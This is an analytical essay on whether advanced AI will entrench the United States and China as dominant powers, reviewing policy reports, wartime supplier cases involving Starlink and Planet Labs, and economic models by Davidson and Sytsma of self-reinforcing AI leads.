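| Large AI systems, total by 2024 | 154 | Rest of the world: 177 |
| All research and development as a share of GDP, 2022 | 3.6% | Israel: 6.0%; South Korea: 5.2%; China: 2.6%; EU: 2.1% |
| Best models, late 2025 | Sets the frontier | Six other countries no more than 11 months behind |
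| Share of ChatGPT traffic, November 2025 | 19% | Rest of the world: 81% |

The American lead is very large in private investment but much smaller in the quality and use of models. The Council also cites an estimate that China's public sector would spend $56 billion on AI in 2025. Adding that to China's private investment would reduce the investment gap from twelve to one to less than two to one, although this combines figures from different years and leaves out American government spending.

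The report also lists estimates of how much AI will add to GDP, most of them over about ten years, which range from around 1% to 45%. If the United States produced 25% of world output and, in the extreme case, AI benefited no other country, a 1.5% gain in American GDP would raise the country's share to 25.3%, a 7% gain to 26.3%, and a 45% gain to about 33%. Even then, most of the estimates are too small to change any country's rank.

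The Council excludes AGI from its analysis but notes the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that AI able to do every human task could make the economy grow by 45% a year. Growth that fast could leave other countries far behind, so the strongest version of the thesis depends on a scenario the Council chose not to analyze.

The Council works for the president, and the report is partly an argument for his programme. Its final section covers the administration's tax law, deregulation and energy policy, which it says will help America dominate AI. Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026) described the report in those terms. Most of the figures come from outside organisations such as Stanford and Epoch AI, so they are more reliable than the conclusions the Council draws from them.

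The Council finds it unsurprising that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year from late 2022 to late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7. But Qatar didn't join until January 2026, after that period had ended, and a partnership can't have caused growth that came before it. The members may simply be countries that were already growing quickly.

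In April 2026 the administration repeated the argument almost word for word in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of the annual Economic Report of the President. One of the few changes was from global "dominance" to global "supremacy".

### The same prediction as a warning

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of the same forces but consider the result dangerous. They think that, in the extreme case, almost all power in the world could end up with one country, one company or even one person. If AI replaces most human labour, income will go mainly to the owners of capital and land, and people or countries without much of either will no longer be able to catch up through hard work.

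They also worry that a temporary lead could become permanent. The leading country might:

- buy up rare minerals and the best sites for generating power before others realise their value
- build huge solar farms on the high seas or in space, where ownership is unclear
- file patents on an unprecedented scale
- use its influence to write international rules that suit it.

This adds to the four mechanisms, because a country could use such methods to keep its position even after losing its technical lead.

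Their recommendation is close to the opposite of the White House's. They want democratic countries to share data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves, and many parties to keep access to frontier AI. They also point out that if the United States began to pull clearly away from China, China would have a reason to use force while it still could. The economic arguments for entrenchment mostly leave this possibility out.

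Korinek and Vipra also worry about concentrated power, but they focus on companies. They suggest governments could counteract the intelligence feedback loop by making leading developers share research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools. A government that sees its national lead as a strategic asset is unlikely to require this, at least when the outsiders are foreign.

### What happened to Britain's lead

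The Industrial Revolution gives some support to the fear that AI will divide the countries that use it from those that can't, but much less to the hope that the first country to develop it will stay ahead. The countries that industrialised stayed ahead of those that didn't for more than a century. Britain industrialised first and had a very large lead, but by 1914 both the United States and Germany had overtaken it in manufacturing.

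Britain also tried to keep its technology to itself. It restricted machinery exports until 1843 and for decades banned skilled workers from emigrating. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, left for the United States anyway and helped to build a successful mill there from memory. Controls on chips could be more effective, since nobody could rebuild a chip factory from memory, but controls on trained models might not be.

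The political scientist Jeffrey Ding offers an explanation for Britain's decline in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry, give the advantage to the state that spreads them most widely, whoever invented them. Their largest effects come only after many industries have reorganised to use them, which takes decades. Ding therefore thinks the usual account, in which a state rises by dominating the most innovative new industries and taking the profits while others lag behind, is wrong for these technologies. To spread them, a state needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt them, more than it needs a few outstanding scientists.

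In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and to the mechanical engineers who made it possible. In the 1980s, Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because computers spread more widely through the American economy.

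Ding's argument weakens the case for entrenchment where that case relies on having the best models. A country could lead in AI research for years and still fall behind one that put slightly older systems into more of its factories, hospitals and offices. China might do this, given its share of world manufacturing. But the argument strengthens the part of the case that relies on early adoption, and Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because it trains AI engineers at a wider range of universities. If he is right, America could keep its lead over China for reasons that have little to do with chips or frontier models.

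The Council's adoption figures don't show which country Ding's theory favours. About 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2025, up from less than 4% two years earlier, but the report has no comparable figure for China. Israel and Singapore had the highest use per person of Anthropic's Claude models. On Ding's view this should help them, but they are much too small to become poles.

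Ding's theory might also not apply to AI. It is based on earlier industrial revolutions, in which people had to adapt each new technology themselves. If AI systems could do that work, a shortage of engineers would matter less, and access to the best systems would matter more. And if the intelligence feedback loop is strong, a lead in building models could become overwhelming within a few years, long before wide adoption had made much difference.

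## The case for two dominant states, dependent allies and powerful companies

Some analysts accept part of both arguments and expect AI to strengthen the United States and China while leaving most other countries, including rich ones, dependent on one of the two. Other writers think AI companies are becoming powers in their own right, or that some smaller states will gain influence as go-betweens for the two rivals.

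### A two-country race

If power comes both from building the best models and from using AI widely, the United States and China are each concentrating on one source of it. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which the bank's Center for Geopolitics wrote for corporate clients, calls AI "fundamentally a two-country race" between these strategies. The United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting advantage. China puts more effort into cheaper models that are good enough for most purposes, and into spreading them through its own economy and across the developing world.

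The bank estimates that American companies spent $490 billion on AI in 2025 and Chinese companies $98 billion. China generated 10,707 terawatt-hours of electricity that year, more than twice the American total of 4,670. The bank concludes that the United States still leads overall, mainly because of its chips, models and capital, but that China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. Its analysts reached this judgement by weighing seven very different dimensions without a common unit.

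CFR also names the United States and China as clear winners in developing AI, but it doesn't assume that they will gain the most from it economically. It cites a Microsoft estimate of the share of people in each country who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore ranked near the top, and the United States ranked 24th. The two-country race is therefore mainly about who supplies AI.

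The American lead in hardware depends on allies and partners for several essential steps. But the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have joined American export controls on China, so their strengths have so far added to American power more than they have created separate centres of power.

Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describe the danger for countries other than the United States and China as "technological vassalage". According to their figures, quoted in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026), the two countries employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers and control 90% of its computing power.

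### Multipolar by output, bipolar in AI

Countries compare very differently depending on the measure. The table shows GDP from the IMF, Segal's count of notable models, and data-centre capacity from the International Energy Agency, as cited by JPMorganChase.

| | United States | China | EU | EU relative to United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $26.9 trillion | $19.4 trillion | $17.8 trillion | 66% |
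| Data-centre capacity | 53.7 gigawatts | 31.9 gigawatts | 11.9 gigawatts | 22% |
| Notable AI models, 2024 | 40 | 15 | 3 (all of Europe) | 8% |

The United States, China and the EU all have very large economies, but the EU is a distant third in data centres. One reason is that GDP counts everything a country produces, and most of that, such as housing and haircuts, needs no frontier model. Another is that building a frontier model takes a great deal of money, power and chips under one organisation's control, and adding up the GDP of 27 countries doesn't bring those resources together. A country can also keep its GDP rank while becoming more dependent on others, as Germany would if its factories ran on American AI.

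Europe and Japan could also fall behind without becoming poorer. CFR expects Europe to benefit from AI as a "smart second mover", especially in robotics, healthcare and industrial automation, and thinks its labour laws might spare it some of the disruption that American workers face. But if the EU grew by 1% a year, the United States by 2%, and China by the 4.2% that CFR says it needs to meet its 2035 income target, the EU would lose ground to both. Over ten years its economy would grow from $17.8 trillion to $19.7 trillion but shrink from 92% of the size of China's to 67%. The three would still be the largest economies, with the EU well behind the other two.

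In this outcome, whether AI strengthens the existing powers depends on which ones you mean. The United States stays at the top, but China gains and is closer behind. The rich countries as a group lose ground because most of them are neither developing the best AI nor growing quickly.

Some figures suggest that the United States is the only dominant state. Data-centre capacity includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, and JPMorganChase cites an estimate that up to 80% of China's data centres may be idle, partly because China can't make enough advanced servers to fill them. The OECD (a club of mostly rich economies) estimates that the United States received 75% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025 and China 5%. All other countries together received 20%, four times China's share, although Chinese companies also get a lot of state funding.

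The best reason to count China as a second dominant state in AI is that it can stay near the frontier despite American opposition. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its V4 model on Huawei chips, and claims that the model trails the best ones by only three to six months. If that is right, China has shown an ability to do without American hardware that no other country has matched.

### Companies as powers

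In *The table Carney wants a seat at?*, Lindsay Newman (2026), an associate fellow at Chatham House, rejects the assumption that states are still the main competitors. She was responding to Mark Carney's advice that middle powers should get "at the table" or end up "on the menu", and she thinks private companies got to the table before them.

She points out that Nvidia's market value is just below Germany's annual GDP and above Japan's. This comparison is misleading because market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while GDP measures one year's output. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, a company worth $4 trillion earns $160 billion a year. A country with a GDP of $4 trillion produces 25 times as much, and can also tax, conscript and make laws.

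Her better evidence is that governments now buy capabilities that only their own agencies used to have. SpaceX and Blue Origin lead much of space exploration, and Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, carries both civilian traffic and battlefield intelligence in Ukraine. Anthropic reported disrupting an Iranian attempt to use its Claude model to target American warships, and disrupting such attempts is the kind of work intelligence services do. Newman accepts that states also play an active role.

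The main reply is that a company's home government can force it to comply. Both leading governments have done this recently:

- Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up whose founders had moved it to Singapore. Beijing barred the founders from leaving China and ordered the companies to undo the sale.
- In March 2026 the American Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company tried to stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while the case continued. Gupta reports that Anthropic then reopened talks with the White House, and that its rules for classified military work might end up different from its usual ones.

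Those who think companies hold the power can reply that governments need them. JPMorganChase calls Anthropic's Mythos the most strategically consequential AI model so far, yet the Pentagon had just shut Anthropic out. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which had no comparable system of its own, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Oracle to put AI on its classified networks. Companies also influence the rules. The bank says that leading AI companies told Washington that limits on exports and investment would cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier, and that this reinforced the Trump administration's shift towards treating commercial success as a national asset.

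I think the number of alternative suppliers largely decides whether a government or an AI company has the upper hand. The Pentagon could punish Anthropic because OpenAI stepped in within hours. It would have had much less room to do so if only one company had been able to do the work, and a government in that position could have to negotiate with its supplier almost as an equal. There may also be fewer real alternatives than AI brands, because a few cloud companies own the computing power.

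Even a company that can resist its own government is unlikely to weaken that government's position abroad. Anthropic could at least sue in an American court, but a foreign army that relies on Claude could not expect the same protection. Gupta points out that Chinese suppliers are no safer, because Chinese law requires them to cooperate with the state's security services. For foreign customers, American and Chinese companies therefore mostly extend the power of their home states.

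### Two wartime cases

According to Gupta, Ukraine sent sea drones carrying explosives towards Russian warships in Crimea in 2022. The drones lost their connection on the way and washed ashore because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had decided not to activate Starlink in the area. The details are disputed, including whether SpaceX switched off a working service or declined to extend it. In either case, a private supplier limited a military operation, and Ukraine had no legal means of overruling the company.

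The case is good evidence that companies have power of their own, since according to Gupta, Musk made the decision, not the American government. It also suggests that the most dangerous restrictions may be ones the customer hasn't planned for. The case shows that dependence can constrain a state at a critical moment, but not that the state would have been better off without the service, since Ukraine kept using Starlink.

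In the second case, a government made the request. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. In March, Planet Labs, a Californian satellite imagery company, began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. In early April it told customers that, at the American government's request, it would indefinitely withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone, including all those taken since March 9. It made case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or where it judged release to be in the public interest.

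American officials feared that Iran would use the pictures to target their forces. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space security non-profit, doubted that the policy would affect the battlefield much and thought it would mainly limit what the American public could find out. Planet's images had already helped show the extent of the damage from a strike on an Iranian school. According to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*, the company later restored about 250,000 images, which revealed destruction at nearly 800 Iranian military sites.

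*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report from November that the restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where the United States has no official military presence. Vantor, another American imaging company, had introduced similar limits earlier and attributed them to its own policies. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

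The American government got this result by asking. It is one of Planet's largest customers, which gave it influence over the company that other customers lacked, even before any new regulation. Governments that bought Planet's images to follow the war, and aid agencies that used them to find refugees, lost access because of a request they had no part in. Germany has bought dedicated satellite capacity from Planet, with the data platform on European cloud servers, but this protects it only partly because the supplier is still American.

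The Planet case also shows the limits of this control. Kevin O'Connell, identified in NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) as head of the American Office of Space Commerce, said that China could easily supply its own pictures of the same areas. The European Space Agency also publishes images, but researchers tracking the destruction in Gaza needed sharper American ones as well. A customer who wants to avoid relying on one of the two leading states may therefore have to turn to the other, as the bipolar reading predicts.

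Both cases concern satellites, which few companies operate, whereas a buyer of AI has more sellers to choose from. But restrictions on AI can be harder to detect. Gupta raises the possibility of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier slows a model down, makes it slightly less accurate or replaces it with an older version. An army would notice a missing satellite photograph, but it might not notice for some time that its targeting software had become worse.

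### Brokers between the rivals

Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics is more optimistic about states in the middle. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) defines "technological swing states" as countries that have substantial technical capacity and ties to both rivals, but can't impose rules on everyone else.

Her theory starts from the fact that nobody can fully explain why a large AI model gives a particular answer, even with access to all its parameters. Governments therefore have to judge AI systems by procedure, using audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as drug regulators can approve a medicine based on clinical trials without knowing exactly how it works. This gives authority to whoever runs procedures that others trust. The United States and China can't credibly check each other's AI or promises about it, so a country that both of them deal with can certify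 systems and translate between their rules.

Tran distinguishes three strategies, each with an example:

- *Delay and hedging.* South Korea makes more than 60% of the world's memory chips. It is an American ally, but more than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024. When the United States restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories.
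- *Selective alignment.* Singapore works with different powers on different issues. Much of Southeast Asia's data passes through its cables and data centres, and companies have adopted its 2019 framework for governing AI as a template.
- *Normative intermediation.* India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI away from security and towards development, and Tran finds similar language in later negotiations.

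South Korea is the most convincing example, because it had enough leverage to get waivers from American rules, a concrete concession worth a lot of money. But it didn't have enough to change the rules themselves. When the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might revoke the waivers, Seoul could do little except negotiate and invest more at home.

The evidence that brokers can shape the rules is weaker. In February 2026 the United States and China both attended a summit on responsible military AI, but neither signed its twenty principles. A few months later, after Trump and Xi met in Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on AI between the two governments. If the rivals can negotiate with each other, they have less need for brokers.

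Tran uses network theory to describe her cases, without measuring any country's position. She doesn't claim that a central position leads directly to influence or that the three governments planned these strategies. Her theory depends on the two rivals being roughly comparable in power. South Korea can bargain because Washington has to worry about pushing it towards Beijing, and that worry would fade if the United States pulled so far ahead that China had little to offer.

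## Whether a lead in AI grows or fades in economic models

How much leverage countries such as South Korea keep depends on whether an early lead in AI tends to grow or shrink. Tom Davidson's simple model describes how a large economy could outgrow the rest of the world. In a more detailed model by Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, a lead in AI produces the resources needed to widen it. The follower can also catch up in both models, and the outcome depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

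### Why a larger economy might pull away

In an essay for Forethought, Davidson observes that countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, a steady pace that leaves their relative sizes unchanged. He thinks AGI combined with robots that can do physical work would break this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on making more workers. Those workers would produce more output to spend on still more workers, so growth would keep speeding up. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to raise growth much.

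He represents this loop with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is the strength of the feedback. A country's growth rate equals k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, the larger initially grows at 2% a year and the smaller at 1%.

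| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's toy example, the follower was one period behind on the same path. Here the two countries have identical technology and start at the same time, but differ in size.

The formula gives the larger country infinite output in year 50, so it can only describe the period before land, energy or the limits of technology slow growth. The argument works only if growth becomes very fast before then. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He finds it plausible that both cognitive labour and physical infrastructure could eventually double in weeks.

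### Trade and self-sufficiency

The equation assumes that each country grows using only its own resources. But countries that trade with each other grow more like a single economy, so Davidson's first objection to his own argument is that the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of the country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries producing the other three-quarters traded freely and had the same AI, they would pull ahead of the United States. By the time American output had grown by 25%, theirs would have reached two and a half times its starting level, and the ratio of their output to America's would have risen from three to one to six to one.

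A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the United States could get there. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, going from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%. He thinks China could also pass one half if it led in AI, especially if advanced AI required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so as a bloc they could outgrow the rest without first increasing their share.

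The British precedent only partly supports Davidson's argument. It shows that a leader's share can grow a lot, but Britain's rise took generations and other countries overtook it. Davidson's argument requires the leader's share to grow before any other country industrialises with the same technology.

His second objection is that no country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about lithography. Davidson imagines that a sudden break cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and it could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year or faster. It could also decouple gradually, or threaten a break to negotiate trade terms that preserved its lead.

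This reply works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If the United States produces 60 units and everyone else 40, a break that cuts American output by two-thirds and everyone else's by half leaves each side with 20, and the United States loses its majority. Whether the leader or the rest would lose more output depends on which inputs each could replace first, and Davidson doesn't try to estimate that.

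### Copying when AI does the work

Davidson finds his third objection, copying, the strongest. Because of it, he tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI, whether the United States or China, probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would, but he thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip controls.

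One commenter on the essay thought Davidson had overestimated how well other countries could copy the leader, because leaks, spying and reverse engineering all happen at human speed. If AI made technical progress 100 times faster in the leading country, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take a new product apart, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also have less to find, because few humans would know the important secrets. The commenter concluded that even a small country such as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a large enough head start and was not attacked or blockaded.

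Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because a finished product gives the copier more clues. The commenter replied that this holds only if the followers' AI is nearly as good as the leader's. Davidson partly conceded, saying that if AI research accelerated sharply enough, systems six months apart could differ vastly in ability, and a German company using Chinese AI might copy American products too slowly to catch up.

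He still disagreed on another point, arguing that the leader would still want the machines and know-how of existing companies, and that a company like ASML could demand a large share of the gains or wait six months and make a deal with the runner-up. The commenter expected advanced AI to bypass such companies by hacking them, buying them or outbidding them for their suppliers.

Davidson and the commenter disagree mostly about how long the follower's delay is relative to the economy's doubling time. If the leader's economy doubles once a year, a follower six months behind has an economy smaller by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 64. Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year after AGI, a pace that a follower could survive. The commenter's conclusion requires factories and robots that reproduce themselves within a few months, and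 nobody has built anything close to that.

### Precedent, space and a single company

Davidson's fourth objection is that the winning group could itself divide in the same way. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. By his argument, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who expected this might prefer that no group ever outgrew another.

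He thinks the objection could fail in several ways, two of which he finds especially convincing. A bloc with a common ideology, such as democracy, might trust that no faction within it would find an equally strong reason to break away. And if the winner is one country, its government can stop half of its economy from leaving the other half behind. The second point is hard to dispute, but the first looks weaker for the present American alliances, whose members keep their own trade policies and have reason to ask what would happen to them once the authoritarian countries were no longer competitors.

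Space could make a lead permanent. About a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have an enormous advantage. Without new resources, a leader with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others would catch up. If it had claimed 90% of the solar system's resources by then, others couldn't catch up. Davidson is unsure whether a country with, say, 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources. If it couldn't, space would only preserve an existing lead.

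Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his scenario, the company monopolises frontier AI, buys $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of productive capital. To overtake it in that time, the company would need its capital to double every month, which would bring it to $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, it would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. The company would also need governments not to intervene. Davidson thinks a company outgrowing the world is unlikely but plausible, and he later raised his estimate of its chances.

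### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Most technological leads have faded. A summary of the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage* cites Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors as examples, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 as an apparent sign that the same was happening in AI. But according to the summary, countries with equally good models can still end up with very different incomes.

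Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, asks under what conditions a lead would feed itself. He models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- the technology gap, meaning how good each bloc's AI is
- the deployment gap, meaning how widely each uses it
- the hardware gap, meaning how many chips and data centres, and how much energy, each has to run it on.

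A fourth gap, in ordinary capital such as factories, follows the others quickly or slowly depending on the version of the model. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the blocs. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice the other bloc's level, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times that level.

The leader starts with an advantage that fades after 3 to 24 months. Six numbers then largely determine what happens to the gaps.

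| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks (negative) or grows (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves the leader's technology, through experience and data | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens its use | 0 to 1 |
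| μ | How much higher income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Copying closes the technology gap when λx is negative, but the gap grows when λx is positive because better AI helps to build still better AI faster than rivals can copy it.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

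If λx and λz are both negative, each gap on its own would close. But each gap also widens the other, and the lead compounds when βρ > λxλz. Here βρ measures the strength of the loop from technology to use and back, and λxλz measures the strength of the forces that close the gaps.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can't use more AI than its chips allow, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap in the first equation. Income now drives the loop by paying for chips:

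change in hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the hardware gap, and the lead compounds when βμ > λx(λh + μ). Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can also protect the lead, because a poorer follower can't afford as much hardware.

### Checking the conditions by hand

Sytsma illustrates the model with four main cases. In "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and advantages fade quickly. In "stable gap", they fade at a medium pace. In "development flywheel", they fade quickly, but learning from use is very strong. In "intelligence explosion", AI improves itself.

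*The stable gap* sets λx, λz and λh at −0.15, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. With plentiful hardware, a technology gap of 1 supports a deployment gap of 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7. Experience from the extra use adds 0.2 times this amount, or about 0.53 a year, to the technology gap, while copying removes only 0.15, so the lead grows. With scarce hardware, the same technology gap supports a hardware gap of 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5. That adds only 0.1 a year, less than the 0.15 lost to copying, so the lead fades.

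For the flywheel, λx, λz and λh are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9 and μ is 0.1. With scarce hardware, a technology gap of 1 supports a hardware gap of 1, which adds 0.9 a year while copying removes 0.2. The lead grows in both situations. Applying Sytsma's two conditions to all four cases gives:

| Case | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625, fades | 0.0005 < 0.06, fades |
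| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225, grows | 0.01 < 0.015, fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04, grows | 0.09 > 0.02, grows |
| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01, grows | 0.015 > 0.005, grows |

So the "stable gap" is stable only because hardware is scarce, and even then it slowly closes. Its most persistent part shrinks by about 2% a year, so half of it would remain after some 30 years. The lead would seem permanent to a follower, although the two economies are converging in the model.

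The flywheel is the more surprising case, because the leader's technology spreads to others quickly and the AI doesn't improve itself. But it depends on values of β and ρ near the top of ranges that Sytsma chose without data, and he writes that these effects have no empirical precedent.

Using logarithms also makes growing leads look dramatic. In the flywheel with scarce hardware, the logarithm of the gap eventually doubles about every four and a half years. Each doubling squares the lead, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. Sytsma notes that if copying became easier as the gap widened, the lead would stop growing at some very large but finite size.

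### What the simulations found

Because the true values are unknown, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges in the table. He varied the length of the head start and whether ordinary capital adjusts quickly or slowly. The blocs converged in 20% to 24% of runs in every combination. The leader became at least 100 times richer within 20 years in anywhere from 39% of runs, with a three-month head start and slow capital, to 62%, with a 24-month head start and fast capital. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but hadn't become extreme, and the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years.

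A hundredfold income gap would make the world clearly unipolar, since the leader would have 99% of the two blocs' combined income. Opening that gap in two decades would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. With a 30% gap, both would still be great powers on almost any definition.

These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the values, above all the range for λx. A positive λx means that AI progress reinforces itself, which in this model is always enough to make a lead grow. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight draws were positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Income spent on hardware was the main cause in 80 others, and the flywheel alone in two.

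Most of the disagreement about a runaway leader is about whether λx is positive. Around 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and about 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, between 5% and 6% did, and more than half converged. Someone who accepts all of Sytsma's other ranges should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time if they put the chance of self-reinforcing progress (a positive λx) at 10%, and about 70% of the time if they put it at 90%.

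Sytsma has little evidence for the top of the range. He starts from an estimate that AI software already improves as much each year as it would from two doublings of compute, and assumes that automating AI research would make this four times faster. He also assumes that half of the improvement matters for the economy and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed remains after others copy its advances. The result is about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

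A leader whose technology grows 0.53 a year faster, in logarithms, adds a constant 0.53 to the gap each year. In his model, the yearly addition is λx, which increases as the gap x widens. The two agree only when the leader is about 2.7 times ahead, and beyond that point the model exaggerates the divergence that his own calculation supports.

### Whether a follower could stop it

Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower responds once the leader is five times richer. In what he calls full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's chips and supply chains, which lowers β, μ, λx and λh. In ecosystem containment, it uses measures such as standards and procurement rules to limit the spread of the leader's AI to other countries, which lowers β, ρ and λz.

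| | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak to strong | Prevents 3% to 12% of hundredfold gaps | Prevents 30% to 93% |
| Containment, weak to strong | Prevents under 1% | Prevents 10% to 19% |

Where AI improves itself, even strong denial delays the hundredfold gap by little more than a year on average. Strong denial that starts early enough prevents about a quarter of these gaps. Where the lead depends on spending income on hardware, denial works well even when it starts late, though these results come from only about 80 runs.

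Sytsma presents both as options for the follower, but the United States and its allies, which are ahead of China in AI, currently hold most of the levers. China could use denial against them only by withholding inputs such as refined minerals. The results may be more useful for judging what the American side could do if China took the lead than what China can do now.

### What both models leave out

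Sytsma assumes that AI can perfectly replace human labour. He relaxes this in an appendix and finds that a gap in deployment has less effect on income when human workers still matter and few AI systems are in use. The gap can still widen, but the timing would probably change. He also assumes that AI systems stay under their owners' control, that the relationships between the gaps never change, and that each bloc makes a single product. The model includes no explicit trade between the blocs apart from capital flows.

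Sytsma's model leaves out trade, a serious omission because trade is the main reason Davidson expects technology to spread. The model can represent what foreign factories gain from buying the leader's AI only as faster copying and imitation, through λx and λz. Davidson's equation gives every country the same technology, so it leaves out the head start that Sytsma studies.

Both models also leave out political responses. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force against a leader that was pulling away. Sytsma says that economic dominance, as he defines it, is different from the ability to coerce. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, says that the first country to build AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable.

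### Whether AI progress already feeds itself

Evidence on λx has to come from AI research itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out a condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems alone make AI progress speed up, with no growth in human staff or computing power. They describe a loop with three steps:

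1. More capable AI adds to research effort.
2. More research effort improves algorithms.
3. Better algorithms make AI more capable for the same amount of compute.

The strength of each step is the percentage change in its output that follows from a 1% change in its input. Multiplying the three strengths gives the strength of the whole loop. If the result is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the loop still speeds up research, but growth would gradually stop if companies stopped adding staff and chips. Full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee a result above 1, because new ideas may become harder to find, as economists have found in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

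To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from engineers suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since the arrival of coding agents, which write and test code by themselves. That is around 60% of the threshold. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point makes research 2.4 times as productive, while a 15% gain makes it four times as productive.

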